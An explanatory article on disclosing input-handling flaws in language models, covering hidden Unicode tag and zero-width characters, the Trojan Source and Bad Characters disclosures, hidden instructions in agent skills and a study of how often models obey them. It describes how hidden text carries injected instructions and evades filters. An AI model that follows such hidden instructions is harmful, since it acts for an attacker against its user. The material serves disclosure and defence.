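# Vulnerability disclosure and safe harbour for input-handling flaws in deployed language models

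## How software flaws are disclosed, and what changes when a language model reads the input

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker about a security flaw in its product and, usually some weeks later, telling the public. The finder is often someone outside the company, such as an academic, a consultant, a hobbyist or occasionally an ordinary customer. In the software industry's usual routine, the vendor publishes an address for reports and a set of rules, the finder keeps quiet while the vendor repairs the product, and both then publish what was wrong. Many vendors pay for good reports, and some promise not to sue the people who send them.

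The usual routine for disclosing software flaws was not designed for input-handling flaws in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies now let these models read email, web pages and calendars on a customer's behalf. An input-handling flaw is a weakness in how the model, or the software around it, reads that input, which lets unusual or hidden content change its behaviour. A researcher who finds one may discover that the vendor does not consider it a vulnerability, will not pay for it, or cannot fix it. The researcher may also wonder whether the testing broke the terms of service or the law.

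### The ordinary routine

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors deal with each other, describes the usual results in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as a fix or advice on limiting the damage, together with a public record that carries a formal identifier. For example, suppose a company sells parcel-tracking software that delivery firms install on their websites. A researcher types a fragment of database code into the box for tracking numbers, and the page returns another customer's address.

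She first looks for the company's disclosure policy, which states publicly what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and what the company promises in return. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) covers what a vendor should do at each point. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. Under the guide, vendors should limit exploitation to the minimum that confirms the flaw, so the researcher stops at one address. Her report contains a summary, a minimal demonstration and an estimate of the impact. The company should acknowledge it within a set time, for example two or three business days, and keep such reports out of its customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them.

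The company then triages the report. An analyst types the same fragment into the same box and gets the same result, which confirms the bug is real. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts prioritisation next to this check, because the analyst has other reports waiting. Analysts usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that would give the parcel bug a high score. It calculates the score from facts about a flaw, such as whether a stranger can exploit it over the internet and whether it exposes data.

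The developers repair the code and, if they follow CISA's advice, let the researcher check the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, which is its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a record of its root cause and severity. The company and the researcher then publish. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for all parties to publish at the same time. The advisory lists the affected versions so that the delivery firms know whether to install the update, and the bug remains in affected systems until they do.

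A deadline stops a slow vendor from delaying disclosure indefinitely. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, with some room for negotiation, and may publish earlier if it sees strong evidence of attacks. It also acts as a go-between when a finder suspects that several vendors have the same flaw, or when the vendor and the reporter disagree about whether a flaw exists, both of which happen often with language models.

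### Permission, acceptance and payment

A disclosure policy can cover whether a researcher may test a system, whether the vendor will accept a finding as a vulnerability, and whether the vendor will pay for it. Many policies do not separate these questions.

Researchers get permission from a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith research from legal action. Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and report flaws and uses methods that avoid harm. GitHub's safe harbour clause is fairly typical for conventional software. GitHub declares research that follows its policy "authorized", which matters because US computer-access law depends on whether access was authorized. It also promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations, and waives any of its site terms that would forbid the research. GitHub cannot make these commitments for others, and it warns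 researchers that a third party whose systems the testing touches may still take legal action.

The waiver of site terms deserves more attention than it usually gets. CISA's sample clause promises authorisation and no legal action but does not mention terms of service. People test chatbots through accounts, and a vendor could close a tester's account without breaking the promise of no legal action.

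A vendor accepts or rejects a finding based on its programme's scope and exclusions. The scope lists the products and flaw types the programme accepts, and the exclusions list those it does not accept or does not pay for. Payment depends on whether the vendor has a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports meeting its rules. A vendor can have a disclosure policy without one. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy but lets them choose whether to offer a bounty.

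*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure documents of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no reporting channel, 16% had a policy without rewards, 40% ran a bounty, and the remainder gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that did not. The sample comes from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, so it leans towards established companies, and smaller vendors may well do worse.

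In practice, the three answers can differ. Eight vendors in the sample accept AI reports through a separate channel, such as a form or a safety mailbox, but don't pay for them. One answer can also make another unclear. GitHub's clause and CISA's sample policy both protect research that complies with the policy, so when a policy lists a type of flaw as "out of scope", a researcher cannot easily tell whether the vendor is withholding payment or permission.

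### How text reaches a model

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each character a number called a code point. Capital H, for example, is U+0048, where the digits after "U+" are hexadecimal. Display software turns code points into shapes on a screen. A language model instead receives numbers from a program called a tokenizer, which splits the stored text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and gives the model a number for each. The model then predicts the next token from those before it. Display software and the tokenizer start from the same code points, but one may ignore a code point that the other processes.

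Tag characters are the clearest example of the mismatch. They occupy the Unicode block from U+E0000 to U+E007F, which mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to a letter's code point gives the matching tag character. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, Unicode's designers intended these characters as invisible language markers, and they are now used in a few emoji. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by tag letters for the region. Outside these emoji, software usually displays nothing for them.

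Take the visible word "Hello" and put after it the word "cat" in tag characters.

| Part of the text | Code points | What the person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible word | U+0048 U+0065 U+006C U+006C U+006F | Hello | H, e, l, l, o |
| Tag characters | U+E0063 U+E0061 U+E0074 | nothing | the tag twins of c, a, t |

A person reading this greeting sees five letters, but the tokenizer receives eight characters, three of them invisible tag characters. In UTF-8, the common way of storing text, an ordinary English letter takes one byte and a tag character takes four, so the greeting fills 17 bytes instead of five. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a real example, a pair of square brackets that look empty but contain the blog's name in twelve tag characters. Several readers saw gibberish between the brackets because their browsers had guessed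 the wrong encoding, so invisibility depends on the display software as much as on the character.

People were surprised to learn in January 2024 that models can read this hidden text. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, attributed this ability to training data that contained such characters. "Hidden text" here means any characters that the model receives but the screen does not show. Researchers call the form that uses tags "ASCII smuggling".

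A sender can also hide text with zero-width characters, which take up no space, by using two of them as 0 and 1 to spell letters in binary. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a scheme that uses 96 of these characters to encode a twelve-character phrase. Variation selectors normally choose between styles of the same symbol, but there are 256 of them, enough to represent every possible byte. Look-alike letters are visible but deceptive. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have the same shape but different code points.

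Hidden text matters because the model may follow it as instructions instead of treating it as material to process. An application joins its own instructions ("summarise this email") to the email itself and gives the model both as a single sequence of tokens. Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in content such as an email or a web page, and a model that reads the content on a user's behalf then follows them. Hidden characters can be used for this and also for jailbreaks, in which the user supplies the input to get the model to produce what its policy forbids.

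### The comparison with SQL injection

The parcel bug is an SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. The software pasted the customer's text into a command, and the database could not distinguish the two. Prompt injection clearly resembles this, but David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025.

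His argument starts with SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. The program sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. This works because a database distinguishes commands from data. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. In his words, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking the untrusted part of the input. Neither method creates a security boundary, meaning a separation that the vendor undertakes to enforce, for example between one user's data and another's. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

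He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. The sensible response is then to limit what the deputy can do. While an assistant is reading a stranger's email, for instance, it should have no powers that one would not give to the stranger. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, and a tester can check them in the usual way.

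If he is right, a vendor that receives a report that its assistant obeys instructions in emails cannot close it the way the parcel company closed its bug. Hidden text written in tag characters does have an exact fix, which is for the application to delete every code point from U+E0000 to U+E007F before the text reaches the model. AWS gives the code, which takes a few lines in Python. Java stores each of these characters as two halves, and deleting one character can bring two stray halves together into a new one, so a Java filter has to repeat until nothing changes. A minor drawback of the fix is that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales can reach the model as plain black flags.

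David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. The warning does not apply to the Unicode tag block, which has only 128 code points, so a filter can cover all of them. Like a parameterised query, such a filter completely closes one route of attack, and anyone can verify that it does.

It blocks only that route, though. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows how any two invisible characters can encode any message. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters left no visible trace when checked in a terminal, a document and a spreadsheet file. Stripping all invisible characters would damage legitimate text, because some emoji need variation selectors and some languages need invisible marks for writing direction. Tags remain the worst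 because many models read them as instructions unprompted, while the other encodings often need a visible hint or a decoding tool.

A hidden-text report therefore contains two claims. The first is that the person and the model receive different text, which a vendor can fix completely for tags. The second is that the model follows instructions in text it should only read, and there the pessimism seems justified. A vendor that replies "prompt injection has no known cure" has answered only the second claim. The vendor can fairly add that hiding the text sometimes makes little difference. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise fifty emails will not read them first, so an attacker could write the same instruction in plain letters. Hiding matters most when a person looks at the text before the model gets it, such as when pasting a paragraph into a chatbot or approving an action.

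### Where the routine strains

The analyst confirmed the parcel bug by typing the fragment once. A chatbot usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same input can work once and fail later, and the vendor may have changed the model in between. Five vendors in the sample of Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI findings. The sensible remedy is to report a success rate over many attempts, along with the exact circumstances. Reporting forms do not help much with this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need the model's version, the product through which the reporter reached it and the reporter's location. Most forms have a field for the model's name but either omit these details or leave them to a free-text box.

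Repair is just as awkward. Where an exact filter like the one for tags won't work, the vendor can add a detector that catches some attacks or retrain the model so that fewer succeed. Either measure only lowers the success rate, so someone has to decide what rate counts as fixed. OpenAI has argued, in policy text that Piao and colleagues quote, that model-safety issues are a poor fit for bug bounties because nobody can fix them directly. There is also less to publish, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight, with no update for customers to install and no version number for them to check. CISA asks vendors not to make silent fixes, but these are the easiest kind to make to a hosted model.

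The parcel bug was confined to one company, but an attack on one language model often works on others, since rival companies train their models on similar text and use similar tokenizers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder has to report the flaw to each vendor separately, on forms that range from 7 fields to 53. In conventional disclosure, coordinators such as CERT/CC partly solve this problem, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar centre for AI that would forward reports to whoever subscribes to a given model's tag. However, a leak becomes more likely as more companies learn of an unpublished flaw, and a vendor that fixes it in a week will not want to wait for one that needs six months.

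Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what the product is supposed to do. Nobody at the parcel company would say that customers may read each other's addresses, but the intended behaviour of a model is often unwritten. For example, a vendor may not have specified whether an assistant that finds the sentence "reply in French" in a document should reply in French. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for any conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which would cover almost everything that could go wrong with a model. Vendors use much narrower definitions. In the sample studied by Piao and colleagues, seven vendors excluded certain findings as expected behaviour, and eight excluded findings because the reporter could not show sufficient impact.

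Among the vendor policies that named particular AI flaws, nine listed unauthorised data access as in scope and none excluded it. Prompt injection was in scope in ten and excluded in four, while jailbreaks were in scope in three and excluded in eight. Piao and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that the mechanism is irrelevant, so existing policies suffice: a leak of customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL or an email to a chatbot. The second is that models fail in ways that call for their own rules and perhaps their own staff, since the people who patch software are not the people who retrain models. The counts fit the first view for data theft, but they give little guidance on attacks that harm someone without crossing a boundary the vendor has promised to keep.

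### Four test reports

Vendors' rules are hard to compare in the abstract because each vendor categorises flaws differently. Applying the rules to the same four hypothetical vulnerability reports avoids this problem. In each report, the researcher uses only her own accounts, plays the victim herself if there is one, and tells the vendor privately.

| Report | What the researcher demonstrates | Who bears the harm |
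|---|---|---|
| Self-only | Someone pastes text into a chatbot, and hidden text in it changes the reply to that same person. | The person who pasted the text |
| Misleading-answer | A stranger sends a calendar invitation with hidden text, and the recipient's assistant misstates the meeting. | The recipient, who believes a false answer |
| Data-theft | A stranger sends an email with hidden text, and the recipient's assistant sends the recipient's data away. | The recipient, who loses private data |
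| Banned-content | A user types odd characters into a prompt and gets an answer that the vendor's policy forbids. | Nobody in the conversation, though possibly other people later |

The self-only, misleading-answer and data-theft cases can use exactly the same characters and exploit the same weakness in the model, so only a vendor that judges by consequences rather than mechanism will treat them differently. Based on the counts above, almost every vendor should treat data-theft most favourably. Banned-content is a jailbreak, and more vendors exclude jailbreaks than accept them.

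The misleading-answer case is hard to classify. It has an attacker and a victim, but no data leaves the account and the assistant does nothing except give a wrong answer. An analyst could file it under prompt injection or under hallucination, which means false statements that a model makes up. Most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, whereas only one policy in the sample accepted reports of hallucination and six excluded them.

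## Trojan Source, 2021: the same hidden characters reported to software makers and to machine-learning vendors

In 2021, security researchers at the University of Cambridge told makers of programming tools that deceptive characters could disguise malicious code. They also told suppliers of language-processing models that characters from the same family could corrupt translations and let abuse get past filters. Nicholas Boucher, then a doctoral student, worked on both projects with his supervisor, Ross Anderson. Most of the toolmakers took some action, but Google was the only model supplier that visibly changed anything.

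These disclosures are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of conventional and machine-learning disclosure, because the trick and the people reporting it were largely the same. *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson's study of the responses, treats the software disclosure as a natural experiment. The comparison with the models is less tidy because the researchers reported the two flaws by different routes. But no vendor could reply that prompt injection has no known cure, since the models translated or classified text and did not carry out instructions in it.

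### What the characters did

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and Unicode has invisible control characters that set the direction of text that mixes either language with English. Putting one of these characters before the letters a, b, c and a closing one after them makes the screen show "c b a" while the file still stores a, b, c. Nesting the characters lets a writer display the pieces of a line in almost any order.

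A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, follows the stored order. Most programming languages reject stray control characters in code but allow them in comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson give the example of a short Python program that should subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. On screen, the word "return" appears to be part of a comment, but in the file it comes just after the comment ends, so Python executes it and leaves the function before subtracting the money. The attack worked in all twelve languages they tried. It matters most for open-source software because such projects rely on people reading volunteers' code to catch malicious contributions, as the Cambridge group explained when it announced the flaw on its blog (Light Blue Touchpaper, *Trojan Source*, 2021).

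The attack on models came first, in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which used invisible characters, look-alike letters, reordering characters and deletion characters. Deletion characters work like a backspace on the screen but leave the deleted letter in the stored text. If someone puts a zero-width space in the middle of an insult, readers see the insult as usual, but a toxicity filter no longer receives the word it learned to recognise. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied the same attack to automated fact-checkers, describes how the tokenizer replaces such a word with an "unknown" marker or breaks it into the wrong fragments. A translation model then translates the fragments. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, because a search program can try many placements and keep those that push the model away from the right answer.

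Boucher and colleagues tested commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. A single alteration significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. A separate team reported a similar result in *Fall of Giants* (2021), with a list of 24 characters that could disrupt text services. Vendors have since replaced the systems that both teams tested, so the figures don't show how a current model would perform.

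### Ninety-nine days and nineteen organisations

*Bad Characters* went online on 18 June 2021, and eight days later the Cambridge researchers thought of trying the same characters on compilers. They wrote a two-page summary with suggested defences and sent it to 13 companies and open-source projects between 25 July and 4 August. Further reports brought the number of recipients to 19, or slightly more if the vendors that CERT/CC added are counted separately. The embargo was to last 99 days, until 1 November. Boucher's published doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), gives the full chronology.

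An embargo of 99 days is ordinary for a single vendor. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 90 days to produce a patch, and the security company then waits another 30 before publishing details. Zero Day Initiative's *Adventures in disclosure when reporting bugs goes wrong* describes a patch within 120 days as normal. Disclosure to many vendors is harder because they do not all get the same 99 days. The researchers told a private mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems only on 18 October, because the list accepts embargoes of 14 days at most. The maintainers of Julia, a language for scientific computing, were not among the recipients and learned of the flaw when the public did. They then banned unclosed direction characters from comments and quoted text.

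Telling more people earlier also increases the risk of leaks. Before the release, GitHub searched more than a billion public code submissions for the researchers and found two recipients of the disclosure already experimenting with the technique in public. Neither experiment seems to have spoiled the embargo.

### How the software makers answered

Seven of the 19 organisations had outsourced their reporting desks to companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which screen reports and handle bounty payments. These desks often replied within hours, but they closed many of the reports as harmless. An engineer later explained to the researchers that the desks work from a scope the client has written, and a new kind of flaw rarely matches anything in it. Boucher usually got past this by asking for a full-time employee of the client to look at the report.

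Companies that ran their own desks also ignored or stalled some reports until he wrote to someone he already knew there. Outsourcing may therefore have affected how quickly a report was first refused more than whether it was refused. Both kinds of desk were better at handling familiar flaws that are easy to demonstrate, such as SQL injection. Boucher and Anderson found that reports naming the products at risk got the best response, while some organisations only referred them to legal policies.

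Eleven recipients had bounty programmes, and five of them paid bounties of $525 to $5,000, totalling $11,232. Two of the five had at first refused. Boucher reports that commercial firms were more likely to pay than non-profit projects, with a correlation of 0.46 across 19 organisations. This only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and firms predictably had more money to give.

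Non-profits struggled even to receive the report in private. Some open-source teams expect people to report every issue on a public page. The GNU project's C compiler, GCC, is one of the most widely used in the world, but it advertised no confidential address. Boucher's solution was to approach a company like Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and employs people who contribute to many such projects. Its staff can write a fix privately and release it on the agreed day.

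Several recipients could issue CVE identifiers, but none did so for a flaw that concerned the whole industry. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, issued two on the day the researchers asked. CVE-2021-42574 covers the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 covers the look-alike letters. Both are filed against the Unicode specification rather than any vendor's product. Boucher noticed that recipients paid more attention once he added the numbers to existing correspondence, although MITRE had not judged whether the flaw was real.

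Nine of the 19 organisations committed to a patch during the disclosure. The table shows the response for each of the best-documented products and includes the models for comparison.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab (code-hosting sites) | Make direction characters visible to reviewers; GitHub adds a warning |
| Visual Studio Code and Emacs (editors) | Highlight suspicious direction characters |
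| Rust and GCC (compilers) | Alert the programmer by default |
| LLVM (the system behind the clang compiler) | Added a check to a separate tool, not to the compiler |
| Java and Node.js | Declined, as not a bug |
| Python | Might deal with it in a later version |
| Go and C# | Gave no commitment |
| Google Translate | Resists look-alikes and invisible characters, but not reordering |
| Other models in the study | Virtually no change by late 2023 |

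Several of the software fixes were incomplete. GitHub and Bitbucket did nothing about look-alike letters, and none of the three code-hosting sites made invisible characters visible.

Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". It reasoned that the compiler had worked correctly and that the fault lay with whatever tool showed the code to a reviewer. Security Boulevard's *‘Trojan Source’ Makes Scary Headlines—But it’s Not New* (2021) made the same objection more rudely and added that the trick was old. The point has some merit, since criminals had used direction characters for years to disguise the names of malicious files. But either the compiler or the editor can stop the attack, so each team can leave it to the other. Boucher and Anderson prefer the compiler because a defence there protects programmers whichever editor they use. C compilers already warn about a function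 notorious for causing security holes, and a warning about unclosed direction characters would be no more unusual.

Node.js had a better reason for refusing than Oracle did. It runs JavaScript without a separate compiling stage, so a false alarm would appear only once the program was running, possibly in front of customers. False alarms would be rare, since fewer than one submission in 100,000 in GitHub's search contained the suspicious pattern. But 98.8% of those results were harmless, and many were probably produced by poorly written software.

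### Bounties and shared disclosure

By September the correspondence with 13 organisations had become a full-time job, and the researchers asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day and opened a private message board where vendors could talk to each other and the researchers could answer each question once for everyone. Boucher thought highly of the service. However, companies typically pay no bounty for flaws reported through it.

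A researcher who wants to be paid will therefore send separate reports to the vendors with bounties and bring in the coordinator later, if at all. Projects that cannot pay then get less time to prepare, and the companies that depend on their software may too. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher's introduction to the study, calls this mismatch of incentives potentially dangerous. Boucher proposes that bounty programmes accept reports that come through a shared channel and, ideally, reward them. This seems right, because the vendor receives the same information by either route and benefits if its suppliers hear at the same time. The case for accepting shared reports is at least as strong when several companies' language models have the same flaw.

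The researchers had submitted their paper to a leading security conference that reviews papers anonymously, and the agreed release date fell during the review. They obtained written permission to go ahead, but the conference rejected the paper five days after the release, partly because the publicity had revealed who wrote it. Another conference later accepted it, but the episode gives academics a reason to avoid the publicity that gets users to install patches.

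### How the model suppliers answered

The Cambridge group told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about *Bad Characters* before publishing it. Boucher wrote to contacts at the companies instead of using their bounty programmes, because he did not then expect those programmes to cover flaws in machine-learning systems. He also suggested defences. A supplier could clean the text with fixed rules before the model received it. It could instead render the text as an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the model received what a person would see.

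In 2022 Light Blue Touchpaper reported that only Google had done anything, though the researchers had heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. When Boucher submitted his thesis in December 2023, more than two years after the vendors received the reports, he still named Google as the only one that had acted.

The gap is real but smaller than it first sounds. Nine of the 19 software organisations made commitments, just under half, and one of the four model suppliers responded. Four suppliers are far too few to estimate a rate, and one more patch, from Microsoft, would have made the two groups look alike. The figures also omit the variety of the software response, which included advisories and public refusals with reasons. Oracle's answer was disappointing, but researchers could dispute it.

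Boucher suggests several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Operating system developers expect to ship urgent fixes, whereas data scientists come from a different culture and their users expect less dependability. Newspapers covered the attack on code much more than the attack on models. Finally, the technology and its market were immature.

### Technology, harm or the missing channel

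The cost of retraining is the least convincing of these explanations, because the defences Boucher proposed do not require it. A simple filter can delete a zero-width space, and Google's improvement shows that a large commercial service could handle both invisible characters and look-alikes. Reordering is harder because deleting the direction characters leaves the letters in their scrambled stored order, so the supplier has to work out what the screen would have shown. That may be why Google Translate remained vulnerable to it. Compilers have an advantage here because they can print a warning and let the programmer decide, whereas a translation service has to return a translation.

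The responses from Google and Microsoft, which appear on both sides of the comparison, also count against a purely technical explanation. Google improved Translate, but the team behind its programming language Go gave no commitment. Microsoft patched Visual Studio Code but gave no commitment on its language C#. If the nature of machine learning were the main obstacle, Google should have fixed Go and left Translate unchanged. The attitude of the particular team seems to have mattered at least as much as the technology.

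A more plausible reason is that the harm to users of machine-learning systems is less serious. Trojan Source could plant a backdoor in software that thousands of companies install, and it arrived within a year of the SolarWinds affair, in which attackers had done much the same by other means. A wrong translation is closer to the report of a misleading answer than to the report of data theft. Abusive text that gets past a filter hurts the people who read it, who are often not the model supplier's customers and have no contract to cancel. This explanation also fits the finding that reports did better when they named products at risk.

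People responded to the possible harm, however, rather than to any record of attacks. Only 1.2% of the results in GitHub's search resembled the technique, and some of those were harmless or defensive. The Rust project checked every package ever submitted to its public library and found no attacks. Hidden characters had arguably done more damage outside source code by then, since *Fall of Giants* mentions criminals who used zero-width characters in 2018 to get phishing links past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365. Severe potential harm was not enough on its own, because several desks dismissed Trojan Source as no threat until Boucher insisted.

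Boucher's insistence suggests that the reporting channel mattered. The toolmakers faced a fixed publication date, a CERT/CC case and two CVE identifiers, and some acted only after he contacted them again. He mentions none of these for the model suppliers, whom he reached through personal contacts. Later studies of conventional security suggest that a private report achieves little by itself. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), researchers examined 129 organisations from the outside and sent reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems were gone, both in organisations that had received a report and in those that had not. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes similar difficulty in reporting to services that leaked personal data through links in text messages. The researchers could not reach 27 of the services and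 heard nothing from another 132, and one provider that did answer had assumed the report was a scam.

Those organisations were mostly repairing their own websites and servers, so the comparison with companies that sell models is imperfect. Personal contacts rescued the stalled Trojan Source reports, which also suggests that the reporting channel was not the only problem. An official form would have delivered the *Bad Characters* report to somebody, but that person might still have passed it to a colleague who thought it was not theirs to fix. Boucher saw this happen between security teams and machine-learning teams, even inside one company. Outside machine learning, web-hosting companies interviewed for *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also said they left flaws alone because they considered them someone else's responsibility.

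Possible harm and the reporting channel probably both contributed, but both differed between the two reports, so the episode cannot show how much each mattered. Sending the model report through CERT/CC, with the same deadline and its own CVE identifier, would have allowed a cleaner comparison. The problem has persisted despite publicity. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters survive transmission between real phones and still mislead spam filters. The reports about hidden tag characters that model makers began to receive in 2024 are a better test of the channel's effect, since some of those companies had opened a formal channel by then.

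## Hidden tag characters reported to Anthropic and other model makers, 2024 to 2026

On 11 January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside posted a snippet of text on Twitter with a second message hidden in tag characters, according to Cisco's *Understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection*. When the snippet was pasted into ChatGPT, the chatbot drew a picture that the visible text did not request. Johann Rehberger published his tool for writing and decoding such messages a few days later. Embrace The Red was already advising developers to remove tag characters from both a model's input and its output. Filtering the output matters because an attacker can use a model's ability to write hidden text to conceal stolen data in a link.

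Rehberger reported the behaviour to all the major model makers, most of them in early 2024. OpenAI began removing the characters before they reached its models. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, by August 2025 OpenAI was the only vendor he knew of that had dealt with the problem in the model or its API. Google received his report on 22 February 2024 and accepted it as a valid bug, but Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* shows Google's models still following hidden tags eighteen months later. Anthropic, to his knowledge, did not intend to fix the behaviour. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* concludes that anyone building on Claude had to filter the characters themselves.

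Goodside had published the trick before anyone reported it, so none of these companies faced a publication deadline like the one that prompted some toolmakers to act in the Trojan Source case. The early reports would also have looked minor to an analyst in February 2024, much like the self-only test report, in which a person pastes odd text and gets an odd reply. Google's models became good at following hidden tags only with Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and by then they could also run code and open web pages. Unlike most conventional bugs, this flaw can become more serious as models improve, so vendors that close a report of this kind should probably test it again with each new model.

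In the summer of 2025 Rehberger turned to coding assistants, which read a programmer's files and can run commands on their computer. He reported the flaw in Amp to its maker, Sourcegraph, on 14 June, and the company quickly began removing the characters. Windsurf acknowledged his 30 May report but then ignored his further questions. It contacted him about fixes only after he began publishing his findings, according to an update in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*.

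Amazon was willing to fix its assistant, but the flaw was hard to report. On 5 July, Rehberger wrote to an email address he found on the project's GitHub page. Amazon sent him to its disclosure programme on HackerOne, which did not list the company's AI products as in scope, and took a few more days to add them. It declared the flaw resolved on 8 August, 34 days after his first email, and told him it would not issue an advisory or a CVE identifier.

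### A fix that nobody announced

Rehberger's next demonstration, in February 2026, used skills. A skill is a folder containing a plain-text instruction file, which an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and people now share skills much as programmers share code. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger took a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added a line that a person reviewing the file could not see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, followed it and ran a command. Rehberger had turned on automatic approval of commands; without it, a user would have had a chance to stop this one. He also scanned two public collections of skills and found mostly ordinary emoji and no hidden instructions.

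When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused to follow them, although it had obeyed them about a week earlier. Anthropic's chatbot site, claude.ai, still had no such protection for skills. Rehberger could not tell whether Anthropic had introduced a real defence or changed the behaviour by accident.

If a fix is unannounced, users cannot tell which products it covers. Someone who had read that Claude Code now caught hidden text might reasonably assume that claude.ai did too. The stakes are higher for developers, who must decide whether to write a filter. In 2025 the security company FireTail found that Claude appeared to remove tag characters, as Cyber Security News reported, while Rehberger was demonstrating that applications built on Claude followed instructions written in them. Both may have been right about the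 products they tested, but a developer who saw only FireTail's result could have left out a filter that the application needed.

Researchers also lose time because they have to test repeatedly to find out whether the flaw was fixed. Claude sometimes refused hidden instructions even before the change, so a single failed attempt does not prove that there was a fix. A researcher who agreed to wait for a fix before publishing may not know that it has been made. If a later update removes the protection, it is hard to tell whether the vendor broke something or never meant to provide the protection.

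Vendors have only a weak excuse for saying little about tag characters, because they can block them completely. Secrecy makes more sense for detectors that attackers can get around, since a detailed description helps them do it. One line in the release notes would have been enough. Amazon's silence is harder to defend than Anthropic's, because customers install Amazon's assistant as an extension and may need to update it themselves.

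### What *Reverse CAPTCHA* measured

Rehberger's demonstrations show that hidden text can work, but not how often. For *Reverse CAPTCHA*, published in March 2026, the independent researcher Marcus Graves tested five models with 30 trivia questions. Each question carried an invisible instruction, written in either tag characters or zero-width binary, to reply with a particular wrong answer.

Graves also varied how much help the model had. In some runs it received no hint. In others, the system prompt, which holds the application's own instructions, named the code points involved or gave the complete decoding rules. A fourth version combined the complete rules with a more aggressive hidden message that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. He ran every version with and without a tool that let the model execute Python code, and collected 8,308 replies, including those to control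 questions with no hidden text. He counted a model as following the hidden instruction only if its reply contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool | Zero-width text | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
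| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

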